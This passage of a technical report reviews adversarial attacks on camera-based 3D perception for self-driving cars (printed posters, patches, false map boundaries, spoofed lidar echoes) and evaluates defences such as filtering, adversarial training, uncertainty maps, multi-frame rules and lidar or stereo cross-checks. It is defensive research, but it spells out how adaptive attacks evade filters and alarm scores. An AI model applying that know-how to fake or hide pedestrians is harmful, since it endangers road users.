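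The completion network might still fill in the rest, because cars in its training data have roofs, or it might equally treat the poster as paint and leave the space above it empty. *Mirage* (2026), an unrelated study with the same name, provides some distant evidence for the second outcome. It describes a backdoor attack on lidar detectors, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the detector responds to a hidden trigger. The trigger had no car-like 3D shape, and it worked less well on a detector that processed vertical structure before flattening the scene into a top-down view. Scene completion models keep vertical structure through to the output, but they work from images, so the comparison may not hold.

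VoxFormer would probably respond differently from MonoScene. If its depth estimate were correct, it would assign the poster's features to voxels at road level, probably producing a thin layer of "car" on the road surface. A planner that drives only over voxels labelled "road" might still stop for it. OC-SOP seems the most vulnerable, because its detector averages over height, which discards the evidence that a poster is flat.

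Researchers could settle much of this without a new attack by drawing existing posters into KITTI scenes and counting the false voxels at each height above the road. AdvRoad already works on images from KITTI, the dataset that SemanticKITTI builds on.

### What a confidence threshold would remove

AdvRoad's tests counted every box with a confidence above 0.1, and MIRAGE's used a threshold of 0.3. The main results do not show how many false objects would pass a higher threshold, so the success rates may not apply to a car that ignores, for instance, everything below 0.5. A higher threshold would also discard real objects that the detector is unsure about.

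Confidence thresholds work better against accidental errors than deliberate ones. AdvRoad trains its posters to raise the detector's confidence, and its transfer tests used the ten posters with the highest confidence out of 500. If manufacturers raised the threshold, some posters would fail, but attackers could also select posters more strictly.

Scene completion models normally have no such threshold. They pick the most probable label for each voxel, so with the 19 labels in SSCBench-KITTI-360, a model could in principle label a voxel "person" at a probability just above 1/19, or 5.3%. Requiring at least 50% would remove most of the voxels in a false pedestrian with low scores, but it would do the same to many real pedestrians, because current models recognise them poorly. The designer would also need a rule for combining scores, since a detector gives a pedestrian one score and a voxel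 model gives the same pedestrian 81, one for each voxel.

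## Defences that filter the image or retrain the model

Raising a confidence threshold discards weak detections after the model has made them, but other defences act earlier. Filtering changes the image before it reaches the model, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Retraining changes the model's parameters so that the pattern has less effect. Researchers have tested both on depth estimators, 3D detectors and map builders, but apparently not on camera-based scene completion.

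### How filters remove a pattern

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into a sum of coarse and fine ripples, and rounds the strength of each ripple. It rounds the fine ripples more heavily because people hardly notice them. At quality 75, the standard settings round the strength of the finest brightness ripple to the nearest multiple of 50. A perturbation that adds such a ripple with a height of 5 brightness levels changes that strength by about 20, so in a smooth block the rounding removes it. Darkening the whole block by the same 5 levels, as a faint shadow would, changes the value for the block's average by 40. That value is rounded in steps of 8, so the darkening remains.

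Median blur replaces each pixel value with the median of the values around it. In a 3 × 3 window, four altered pixels cannot move the result outside the range of the five unaltered ones, so the filter removes isolated specks. But in the middle of a printed patch, all nine pixels belong to the patch, so the median is also a patch value. Wider windows remove more of the pattern but also more of the scene. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a pedestrian 50 m away is about 8 pixels wide, and a 20-pixel window would largely replace the pedestrian with the surroundings.

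Reducing the bit depth from 8 bits to 4 leaves 16 brightness levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0–255 scale. Rounding usually removes a change of 5 on that scale, but about 30% of the time the change crosses a rounding boundary and becomes 17. The pattern therefore keeps its strength when averaged over many pixels. The reduction also breaks smooth surfaces such as road into bands.

Adding random noise changes the pixel values the attacker computed. But at each pixel the noise is as likely to strengthen the attacker's pattern as to weaken it, so the combined effect of many small changes can survive. The noise also hides faint details of real objects.

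### Filters against patches that distort depth

In *APARATE*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) tested three filters against their own patch, which makes a car or pedestrian seem farther away or vanish from the depth map. They measured errors in normalised disparity, which runs from 0 at the farthest point in the image to 1 at the nearest.

| Filter and settings | Error with the patch | Error on clean images |
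|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 90, 70, 50, 30 | 0.23, 0.22, 0.19, 0.15 | 0.001 at quality 50 and 30 |
| Median blur, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.13, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 | 0.09, 0.08, 0.06, 0.08 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.089 |

It is hard to tell how much the filters helped because it is unclear which unfiltered error to compare them with. Without a filter, the patch caused an error on Monodepth2 of 0.55 for near objects and 0.23 for far ones. The filter results are labelled as near-object results. If that is right, JPEG compression at quality 90 more than halved the error while barely changing the picture. The patch may be unusually fragile, or the filter tests may have used a different mix of objects. Compression at quality 30 removed 73% of the error if the unfiltered error was 0.55, but only 35% if it was 0.23.

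Guesmi and colleagues equate a disparity error of 0.2 with more than 5 m. The conversion depends on how far away the object is, because disparity is inversely related to distance. If the nearest point in an image is 5 m away and the farthest is effectively at infinity, a 0.2 drop in disparity changes an object's estimated distance from 10 m to about 17 m, but from 6.25 m to only 8.3 m.

Median blur left the smallest errors at most settings, but it caused errors of 0.06–0.09 even without a patch. JPEG compression caused much smaller errors on clean images. Stronger noise hardly weakened the patch further, perhaps because Guesmi and colleagues had already added random noise while computing it. They also favoured smooth patterns, which are easier to print and tend to survive compression and blurring. Preparing a pattern for a printer, a camera and changing light therefore also helps it withstand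 filtering.

*Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* reports a similar test with four filters: JPEG compression, reduced bit depth, Gaussian noise and median blur. Without a filter, the patch changed the estimated depth of a car by about 19 m, and the error stayed above 10 m in most of the filtered tests. Median blur weakened the attack considerably, but it also caused noticeable errors on clean images. The car in the paper's opening example is less than 7 m away, so errors above 10 m almost certainly made the car seem too far away. To create a false obstacle, a pattern must make a surface seem too near, and neither study establishes whether filters would stop such a pattern.

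### Filters against false map boundaries

In 2026, Wang, Song and colleagues tested filters against attacks on the map builder MapTR, including attacks that add road boundaries. They used JPEG compression at quality 75, a median filter with a 3-pixel window, and DiffPure. DiffPure adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model, which makes the image more like the natural images the model was trained on. The table gives the average number of road boundaries MapTR detected per scene.

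| Attack | Clean | Attacked | JPEG | Median | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, removing boundaries | 8.14 | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| Roadside patch, removing boundaries | 8.14 | 6.58 | 7.61 | 7.93 | 7.89 |
| MIRAGE, removing boundaries | 8.14 | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |
| MIRAGE, adding boundaries | 8.97 | 10.89 | 10.76 | 10.29 | 9.42 |

JPEG compression restored 54% of the boundaries hidden by pixel noise, but only 19% of those hidden by MIRAGE. The median filter restored 81% and 36%, respectively.

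Pixel noise contains a lot of fine variation, which JPEG compression rounds away. MIRAGE's shadows and wet patches can extend across many blocks, like the uniform darkening that survived compression in the earlier example. A filter strong enough to erase them would also erase real shadows and probably lane markings. DiffPure has a related weakness, because an image redrawn by MIRAGE already resembles a natural one.

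DiffPure was better at removing false boundaries than at restoring hidden ones. It removed 77% of the boundaries that MIRAGE had added, compared with 31% for the median filter and 7% for JPEG compression. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that DiffPure smooths away the line-like features that cause false boundaries but leaves the shadows and textures that hide real ones. Their broader conclusion that MIRAGE withstands standard defences is therefore better supported for attacks that remove boundaries than for attacks that add them.

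The main results do not include a test of the filters on unaltered images, but the roadside patch is a rough substitute because it had almost no effect when used to add boundaries. The average number of boundaries detected stayed between 8.94 and 8.97 after each filter, so DiffPure probably did not remove MIRAGE's false boundaries simply by lowering the count in every scene. The average could still hide errors, since a missed boundary and a false one cancel out.

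### Attacks that take the filter into account

In these tests, researchers computed the pattern first and filtered it afterwards. An adaptive attacker would include the filter in the calculation. If g is the filter, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

log p(y* | g(x + δ))

instead of log p(y* | x + δ), so the search favours patterns that still work after filtering.

JPEG compression makes gradient-based attacks harder because its rounding step provides no useful gradient. VoxFormer's yes-or-no grid causes the same problem. The usual solution is to apply the rounding when computing the model's output but ignore it when computing the gradient. The shape-varying patch attack already uses this method to optimise the outline of a circular patch. If a defence adds random noise, an attacker can average the gradients from many noisy copies of the image. DiffPure takes more computation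 to attack because the gradient has to pass through a series of denoising steps, but MIRAGE already computes gradients through its own diffusion model.

To test a filter convincingly, researchers would give the attacker the filter's exact settings, repeat the search for an attack from several starting points and report the strongest attack found. They would also check that the attack gets stronger when larger changes are allowed, because if it doesn't, the search has probably failed.

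### Retraining on attacked images

Adversarial training includes attacks in the training data. Let θ be the model's parameters, y the correct output for image x, and L the training error. The aim is to find

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

with the same kind of limit on δ as in an ordinary attack. The maximum is the attacker's problem, and PGD can solve it approximately. The minimum is ordinary training, but on the attacked images. The two alternate: software computes an attack on the current model, adjusts θ to reduce the resulting error, and then computes a new attack because the model has changed. With ten PGD steps per attack, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. The model learns to resist only the kinds of attack that the inner search covers and manages to find.

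Wang, He and colleagues tried a simpler version on 3D detectors, adding finished posters to the training images and training for two more passes through the data. AdvPoster's success rate fell from 91% on BEVDet and 83% on BEVFormer to below 2%, close to the rate with no poster. AdvRoad, which was designed to be harder to train against than a single fixed poster, still succeeded in about 20% of attempts, down from 63% on BEVDet.

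The AdvPoster result would be much more impressive if the retrained detectors also resisted new posters computed against them. It is unclear whether Wang, He and colleagues recomputed either kind of poster after retraining. They also did not report whether retraining made the detectors worse at finding real vehicles.

In a second test, Wang, He and colleagues trained a small segmentation network to find posters and blanked out those areas before detection. On BEVDet, AdvPoster then succeeded in 19.7% of attempts and AdvRoad in 32.4%. With the stricter 0.5 m limit on position, the rates were 3.9% and 7.1%. They give no figures for how often the network blanked out real objects or road markings. A scene completion model using this defence would lose its direct evidence about the blanked area and have to infer what was there.

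### Adversarial training without depth labels

Many depth networks learn from pairs of images without any measured distances, so there is no correct output y for ordinary adversarial training. Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, solved this problem by using the second image as a check:

1. Software pastes a picture of a vehicle into both images of a stereo pair, with the position and size it would have at a distance of 5–10 m.
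2. An attack changes up to a tenth of the vehicle's pixels in one image, by any amount, to make the vehicle seem farther away.
3. The depth network estimates distances from the attacked image.
4. The software uses those distances to reconstruct the clean version of that image from the pixels of the other one.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the reconstruction and the clean image.

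If the attack makes the network estimate that a vehicle 10 m away is 20 m away, the software copies pixels from the wrong place and the reconstructed vehicle looks distorted. With KITTI's cameras, which are 0.54 m apart, and a focal length of 700 pixels, the copied pixels come from about 19 pixels away from the correct position. The network can reduce the distortion only by estimating the depth correctly despite the attack, except on plain surfaces, where neighbouring pixels look alike.

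The attack in step 2 limits the number of altered pixels, rather than the size of each change, to imitate a printed patch. This improved protection against similar attacks with little loss of protection against ordinary pixel noise. The table gives the average depth error each attack caused in Monodepth2 for objects 5–30 m away. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Original network | Retrained network |
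|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the object's pixels | 6.08 m | 0.25 m |
| A third of the object's pixels | 9.99 m | 0.52 m |
| PGD, limit 0.1 | 11.68 m | 1.53 m |
| PGD, limit 0.2 | 17.10 m | 3.46 m |
| Patch covering a tenth of the object | 2.71 m | 0.39 m |

Cheng and colleagues computed the attacks separately for each network, with access to its parameters, so their test was adaptive, unlike the filter tests. They also drove a car with a printed patch on its back. The patch created a hole in the original network's depth map but not in the retrained network's.

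Retraining reportedly made Monodepth2 only slightly less accurate on ordinary KITTI images. Its mean absolute error rose from 2.13 m to 2.16 m, and its root-mean-square error from 4.63 m to 4.82 m. Retraining an existing network took about 10 hours on one graphics processor. Training from scratch took about 70 hours and gave more protection, but increased the mean absolute error to 2.47 m.

The shape-varying patch study casts some doubt on the finding that retraining only slightly reduces accuracy on clean images. Its patch had less effect on the retrained network than on the original, but the study also reports considerable errors on clean images. It shows these errors only in example pictures, which do not outweigh an average over a standard test set. Both findings could be right if the errors mainly affect vehicles pasted into a scene, because the standard test set contains none. Cheng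 and colleagues measured an attack's effect as the difference between a network's distance estimates with and without the attack, not as the error against the true distance. A network that placed a pasted car at the same wrong distance in both cases would therefore appear highly resistant.

Retraining gave weaker protection for unfamiliar objects. An attack on a tenth of the pixels caused an error of 0.25 m on a black SUV used in training, but 1.41 m on a white saloon and 1.62 m on a traffic barrier. Without retraining, the errors on the saloon and the barrier were 4.26 m and 4.48 m. Cheng and colleagues did not include a pedestrian in these tests.

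One of the additional tests also suggests that stronger attacks might exist. APGD, a refinement of PGD, should cause at least as large an error, but on the retrained network it caused an error of only 0.93 m, compared with 1.53 m for PGD at the same limit. APGD evidently did not find the largest possible error, and PGD may not have either.

For false-object attacks, the biggest gap is that the training attacks only pushed objects farther away. Training the network to estimate depth correctly might also protect against attacks that bring surfaces closer, but these results do not establish that. Cheng and colleagues also do not expect the defence to protect against distortions such as a water droplet on the lens, since nobody optimises a droplet to mislead a network. The defence might also fail against a scratched lens for a similar reason, although He and colleagues did optimise their scratches.

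The three depth networks that Cheng and colleagues retrained date from 2019 to 2021, so the numbers are a poor guide to newer ones.

### Comparing the tests

The table includes two results from earlier in the report, one for adversarial training of the driving model UniAD and one for the point filter tested against PointCA. "Adaptive" means the attacker computed the attack against the defended model.

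| Defence | Model | Attack | Result | Cost on clean data | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 30 | depth network | APARATE patch | error of 0.15 remains | 0.001 | no |
| Median blur, setting 5 | depth network | APARATE patch | error of 0.13 remains | 0.09 | no |
| Four image filters | depth network | shape-varying patch | error usually above 10 m | noticeable for median blur | no |
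| Median filter | MapTR | pixel noise hiding boundaries | 81% restored | no direct test | no |
| DiffPure | MapTR | MIRAGE adding boundaries | 77% of additions removed | no direct test | no |
| Retraining on posters | BEVDet | AdvPoster | success falls from 91% to under 2% | not reported | unclear |
| Retraining on posters | BEVDet | AdvRoad | success falls from 63% to about 20% | not reported | unclear |
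| Blanking out posters | BEVDet | AdvRoad | success falls from 63% to 32% | not reported | unclear |
| Self-supervised adversarial training | Monodepth2 | a tenth of the object's pixels | error falls from 6.08 m to 0.25 m | mean error up 0.03 m | yes |
| Adversarial training | UniAD | PGD | planning error falls from 2.43 m to 1.72 m | planning error up 0.20 m | yes |
| Outlier removal | PCN (point cloud completion) | PointCA | error 47% above normal remains | error up 8–17% across models | no |

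None of these entries covers camera-based scene completion. The PointCA test comes closest, but its filter removes 3D points and so has no direct equivalent for camera images.

The self-supervised method would be the easiest to try on a completion model that uses a depth map. Researchers could replace the depth network in the single-camera version of VoxFormer with a retrained one and count false voxels with and without an attack. They would also need to check the correction network, which learned to repair the original depth network's errors and might be worse at repairing those of the retrained one.

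MonoScene has no separate depth network, so it would need adversarial training of its own. Training it against an attack that maximises the average error over two million voxels could leave it vulnerable to false pedestrians, because an 81-voxel pedestrian adds little to that average. The training attacks would have to be designed to create false people at many positions, including hidden ones. Training might then make the model predict fewer people overall, so the test on clean images would have to count missed pedestrians as well as false ones.

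## Checks on the output: uncertainty, later frames and other sensors

Filters and adversarial training are meant to keep false pedestrians out of the completed scene. A driving system can also check the scene after the model has produced it, by measuring the model's confidence, waiting for more images or comparing the prediction with another sensor. These checks do not have to recognise the attacker's pattern. But a check that is too strict will also reject real pedestrians, especially in hidden regions, where the model's output is inferred rather than observed.

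### How confident the model is about each voxel

*ET-Former* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early completion model that outputs an uncertainty map along with the labels. Like VoxFormer, the model has two stages. The second stage converts each voxel's features into a distribution of possible features with mean μ and variance σ², draws a sample from it and decodes the sample into a label. The variance serves as the voxel's uncertainty.

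Training pulls the variance in two directions. Random variation in the features makes the labels less accurate, so the training error for the labels pushes σ² down. A second term penalises ranges that differ from a standard bell curve. For each feature, the usual form of this penalty is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

which is smallest when μ = 0 and σ² = 1. The variance should therefore end up low where the decoder needs a precise value and higher elsewhere. Training never compares it with how often the labels are wrong.

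Liang and colleagues show their uncertainty map for three example scenes. Uncertainty is high behind buildings and vegetation and outside the camera's view. In one scene it is also high where the model wrongly predicts terrain blocking a road, so the map can flag a false surface, but they don't report how often it does so and did not test it against an attacker.

In the example of the pedestrian behind the van, the map would probably mark the hidden space as uncertain whether or not the model predicted a person there. If the planner ignored uncertain voxels, it would discard correct predictions of hidden people as well as false ones. The planner could instead slow down near any large uncertain space, but it would then behave much the same with or without the false pedestrian.

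In *VoxSAOR*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure of uncertainty, one minus the probability of the most likely class. If a model gives a voxel a 60% probability of "person" and 40% of "empty", the uncertainty is 0.4. VoxSAOR is a training method that aims to make the labels more accurate and these probabilities more reliable.

The method compares voxels near the edge of an object with voxels of the same class in more uniform surroundings, and records how their features differ. During training, it adds random differences of this kind to the features, at a different strength for each of two output networks, and trains both networks to predict the correct labels. In normal use, it adds nothing and averages the two networks' probabilities.

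Duan and colleagues measured reliability with the expected calibration error. This groups voxels by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of voxels in group b and N is the total. They also reported the average negative log-probability of the correct label, which the table converts back into a typical probability. Both measures give empty and occupied voxels equal weight. SGN, CGFormer and VoxDet are three existing completion models.

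| Model | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, with VoxSAOR | Probability of correct label, original | Probability of correct label, with VoxSAOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGN | 23.1 points | 23.0 points | 21% | 23% |
| CGFormer | 22.1 points | 19.7 points | 28% | 38% |
| VoxDet | 16.3 points | 16.2 points | 43% | 44% |

Only CGFormer improved much. Even for VoxDet, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is still about 16 percentage points. These averages cover all classes, so they do not show how far to trust the label "person".

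VoxSAOR's training also differs from adversarial training in that it adds small, random changes and makes them even smaller near the edges of objects. Almost all of a false pedestrian would count as edge, because only seven of the 81 voxels in a person-sized column are completely surrounded by other voxels of the column. The method also skips any class with fewer than 32 suitable voxels in a training batch, which may often exclude people.

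Duan and colleagues did not test any attacks either, and their uncertainty measure would probably detect mainly weak ones. An attacker who wants to create a false pedestrian maximises the probability of "person" in the target voxels. Raising that probability from 30%, when "person" is barely the most likely class, to 90% lowers the measured uncertainty from 0.7 to 0.1.

If a check uses some other alarm score A, the attacker can include it in the objective and maximise

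J(δ) − μA(x + δ),

where J is the attack objective from before and μ now sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm. Against ET-Former, A could be the variance in the target voxels. A convincing test of an uncertainty map would have to include this kind of adaptive attack.

### Objects that do not fit any known class

A completion model has to choose from a fixed list of classes, so it may label a cow in the road as a car. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such "out-of-distribution" objects, which are unlike anything in the training data. Their model, OccOoD, gives each voxel an anomaly score as well as a label.

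To build test scenes, the researchers used an image generator to paint animals, furniture, rubbish bags and other unexpected objects into KITTI street scenes, then used estimated depth to place them in the voxel grid. Three people reviewed more than 30,000 images and kept 500.

For classes made up of separate objects, such as cars and people, the anomaly score is

S = 1 − cos(l, l̄),

where l is the voxel's list of raw class scores and l̄ is the average list for voxels with the same label. The score is zero when the two lists have the same proportions. For road, vegetation and other large areas, OccOoD uses entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. Voxels that the model labels "empty" automatically get the lowest anomaly score.

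OccOoD achieved an AuROC of 65.9% on one test set and 67.3% on the other. AuROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous voxel scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. SGN, the source of much of OccOoD's design, achieved 66.0% and 66.3% with the same kind of anomaly score. OccOoD did better on a measure that combines precision with the share of anomalies found and allows position errors of up to 1.2 m. It scored 38.7% and 29.2%, compared with 35.1% and 23.5% for SGN.

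These tests concern real objects with the wrong label, whereas a false pedestrian is a familiar label where there is no object. The more closely an attack reproduces the usual class scores of a person, the lower the anomaly score. If the model computes the average l̄ within a single scene, a lone false pedestrian would be compared only with itself. An attack that produced an unusual mixture of class scores might raise the anomaly score, but the main experiments did not include one.

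The rule for empty voxels also limits the method against removal attacks, because if an attacker makes a real person's voxels "empty", those voxels receive the lowest anomaly score. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason for the rule, since the precision-based scores fell from 38.7% to 17.4% and from 29.2% to 11.1% without it. AuROC rose to 75.6% and 73.5%, but most of a street scene is empty, so even a low false-alarm rate there produces many false alarms.

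### Accidental errors and deliberate ones

Some occupancy models have become much more robust to accidental errors. In *Semantic Causality-Aware Vision-Based 3D Occupancy Prediction*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the camera parameters of six-camera models in both training and testing. These parameters describe each camera's position, direction and lens, and vibration in a moving car can cause errors in them.

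The noise lowered the mIoU of BEVDetOcc, an occupancy model based on BEVDet, from 37.1 to 25.1. With the CausalOcc method, it fell only from 38.3 to 35.5. For moving objects such as vehicles and pedestrians, the score fell by 49% without the method and 11% with it. CausalOcc includes a small network that estimates corrections to the camera parameters from the image features.

This is good evidence of robustness to a shaken camera but weak evidence of robustness to attack, because random errors partly cancel out. In the earlier example, changing all of VoxFormer's 1.35 million colour values in the helpful direction, for a gain of 0.00001 each, raised a voxel's "person" score by 13.5. If the directions are random, the typical change is

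0.00001 × √1,350,000 ≈ 0.012,

which is over a thousand times smaller. A model can therefore tolerate strong random noise and still fail under a much weaker computed perturbation. Chen and colleagues' noise also left the images themselves unchanged.

Another part of CausalOcc might be useful as a check. During training, the method traces the 3D features of each class back to the pixels that influence them and penalises the model if, for example, the features at a car's position depend on pixels that show a tree. A driving system could similarly trace a predicted pedestrian back to the image and use a separate segmentation model to check whether those pixels show a person. Chen and colleagues used the tracing only for training. As a strict rule, the check would reject every fully hidden pedestrian, real or false, because none of the pixels would show a person.

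Klingner and colleagues designed an older consistency check to detect attacks. It compares a depth map and a segmentation with the image they came from. The outline of a real pedestrian normally appears as an edge in all three. If an invisible perturbation makes part of a plain wall seem 10 m closer, the depth map gains an outline that the image does not have, and the mismatch can trigger an alarm.

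A patch is harder to catch with this check because it has visible edges of its own. If an attack makes the depth map and the segmentation follow the outline of a printed figure, their edges match those in the image. A false pedestrian behind a van has no outline in the image, so the check could neither confirm nor reject it. For visible space, a completion model could use a version of the check by projecting its voxels back into the image and comparing their edges with the image edges.

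### Waiting for later frames

A planner can ignore an object until it has appeared in several consecutive frames. This works well against accidental errors that come and go. If a false object appeared at a given place in 5% of frames, independently each time, the chance of it appearing in five given consecutive frames would be about one in three million. But a printed pattern is present in every frame, so the errors it causes are not independent.

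An attack still has to last long enough to pass a check across several frames. Wang, He and colleagues tested their AdvRoad posters within a 3 m stretch, which a car travelling at 50 km/h crosses in about two frames at ten frames a second. A rule that requires an object to appear in five frames would therefore reject a false vehicle that appeared only in that stretch.

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a false detection last longer by having pedestrians carry the pattern alongside the car. They used the CARLA simulator and SimLingo, a driving model that describes the scene in text and turns that text into driving commands. The false object was a stop sign rather than an obstacle. The pattern was a picture of a red camellia, a flower that already looks somewhat like a stop sign, with a computed patch hidden in it.

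They computed the patch on a different model, the object detector YOLOv5. On that model it succeeded in 32.6% of tests, compared with 0.7% for the plain flower. For the driving tests, they removed the stop sign from a junction and placed one or two pedestrians on the pavement. With two pedestrians, each T-shirt carried half of the picture, and the halves lined up when seen from the camera. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, in which the car stopped completely while SimLingo reported a stop sign.

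| Picture on the T-shirts | One pedestrian, moving | Two pedestrians, standing still | Two pedestrians, moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| plain flower | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| flower with computed patch | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A single pedestrian standing still also never stopped the car. Across all seven versions of the two-person test, including those with only half of the picture, the car stopped in 19 of 70 runs when the pedestrians moved and in none of 70 when they stood still.

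The evidence that the computed patch mattered is much weaker. The car stopped in five of ten runs with the patch and three of ten with the plain flower, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.65 on Fisher's exact test). With plain T-shirts it stopped in one of ten, and even that difference from the patch is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.14). Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues acknowledge that the flower works by itself and that having pedestrians present made the car more cautious.

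SimLingo detected slightly more stop signs when the two pedestrians with the patch stood still (an average of 25.8 per run) than when they moved (22.3). The number of false detections therefore does not explain the stops. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that the moving patch stayed in view and slowed the car before it reached the junction, which made a full stop more likely.

The attack works only if the pedestrians keep pace with the car and line up from its camera's viewpoint. Of the 27 driving models the researchers considered as targets, only SimLingo responded to stop signs as they required. The results support the view that a false object must persist to affect driving, but the researchers did not test a rule that deliberately waits for several frames.

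### The cost of waiting

Waiting uses up distance that the car might need for braking. If a car travels at speed v towards an object d metres away and the planner waits for t seconds before braking, the constant deceleration needed to stop in time is

a = v² / (2(d − vt)).

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car travels 6.9 m during a 0.5-second wait. If an object is 30 m away when the wait begins, the deceleration needed to stop before reaching it rises from 3.2 to 4.2 m/s². The table gives the values for other distances and waits. It leaves out the time the brakes take to act.

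| Distance to the object | No wait | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.4 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |
| 30 m | 3.2 m/s² | 4.2 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |
| 20 m | 4.8 m/s² | 7.4 m/s² | 15.8 m/s² |

A deceleration of 7.4 m/s² is close to the limit on a dry road, and 15.8 m/s² is far beyond it. The planner can therefore wait half a second at 30 m or more, but waiting that long at 20 m is dangerous if the pedestrian is real. An attacker could exploit this by making a false object appear at short range, where the planner cannot safely wait.

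The planner could also brake gently while it waits. For an object first seen at 30 m, braking at 2 m/s² for the first half-second lowers the deceleration needed afterwards from 4.2 to 3.6 m/s². If the object then disappears, the car has lost only 3.6 km/h. This reduces the harm from a brief false object, but a persistent one would still make the car stop.

Later frames help much less in hidden regions. Suppose the side of a parked van is 1.5 m to the right of the camera's path, and the model predicts a person 1 m beyond the far end of the van and 0.5 m in from its side. When the camera is D metres short of the van's far end, it can see 1.5/D metres in from the van's side at the predicted person's position. The person's position comes into view when

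1.5/D = 0.5, so D = 3 m.

When the camera first sees the space where the model predicted a person, it is only 4 m away, a distance the car covers in 0.29 seconds at 50 km/h. Earlier frames show the van from slightly different positions but never show that space. A false pedestrian could therefore pass a five-frame rule simply because the model repeats the same prediction.

### What a lidar can contradict

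A lidar measures distance by timing how long a pulse of light takes to return, so a picture that misleads a camera does not necessarily mislead the lidar. Suppose a completion model predicts a pedestrian 10 m away, in front of a wall 20 m away. If pulses sent towards the pedestrian return from the wall, they must have passed through the space where the model predicted the pedestrian.

A lidar with beams 0.4° apart vertically and 0.2° apart horizontally would send about 440 beams through the outline of an adult at 10 m, and about 50 at 30 m. If the model predicts a person there but nearly all of those beams return from farther away, the prediction is almost certainly false. Lidar would also easily expose a poster on the road, because it would measure a flat surface where the model predicts a car. A beam that never returns is weaker evidence of a false prediction, because some surfaces reflect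 too little light to register.

The lidar beams stop at the van, so the lidar cannot measure whether the space behind it is occupied or empty. If the planner accepted only objects with lidar points on them, it would discard every fully hidden pedestrian and lose much of the benefit of scene completion. A better rule would distinguish between space the lidar has measured as occupied, space it has measured as empty and space it has not reached. Only a measurement of empty space would count against a prediction.

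A car with a lidar could keep its monocular completion model and use the lidar only to check the output. This check works best when the attacker can deceive only one of the two sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that removes this advantage by making the camera and lidar detect the same false object.

An attacker can deceive a lidar by sending it false echoes. For an echo to appear 10 m away, the light has to arrive about 67 nanoseconds after the lidar sends its pulse, and an error of 1.3 nanoseconds moves the point by 0.2 m, the width of a voxel. To create a false pedestrian, the attacker would need many such points in a plausible shape, at the place where the camera-based model also predicts a person. That is harder than laying a poster on the road, but if it succeeded, a system that relied on agreement between sensors would assign higher confidence to the false object.

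### A second camera

Two cameras can check a claimed distance without a lidar. If they are B metres apart and have focal length f, an object at distance Z appears at horizontal positions that differ between the two images by

fB / Z

pixels, or 35 pixels at 10 m for the camera pair in the earlier example (f = 700 pixels, B = 0.5 m). If an attack makes a single-image depth network place a distant wall at 10 m, the system can compare the wall's pixels with those 35 pixels away in the other image. On a textured wall they will not match.

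The stereo check becomes less precise with distance. A one-pixel matching error changes the estimated distance by about Z²/(fB), which is 0.3 m at 10 m, 2.6 m at 30 m and about 7 m at 50 m. At 50 m, stereo could therefore expose a false surface far in front of a wall, but not one only a few metres in front of it. Stereo matching can also pair the wrong points on plain or repetitive surfaces.

Adding a camera also gives the attacker another target. He and colleagues created a false surface in a stereo system by scratching only one camera's cover. A system could compare the stereo result with a separate depth estimate from each camera, since the scratch leaves the other camera's image unchanged. If the estimates disagree, the planner still has to choose which one to use.

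A second camera would help little in checking the space behind the parked van. If it were half a metre farther from the van's side than the first, it would first see the predicted person's position from 4 m before the far end of the van, instead of 3 m. At 50 km/h, that gives the car an extra 0.07 seconds.
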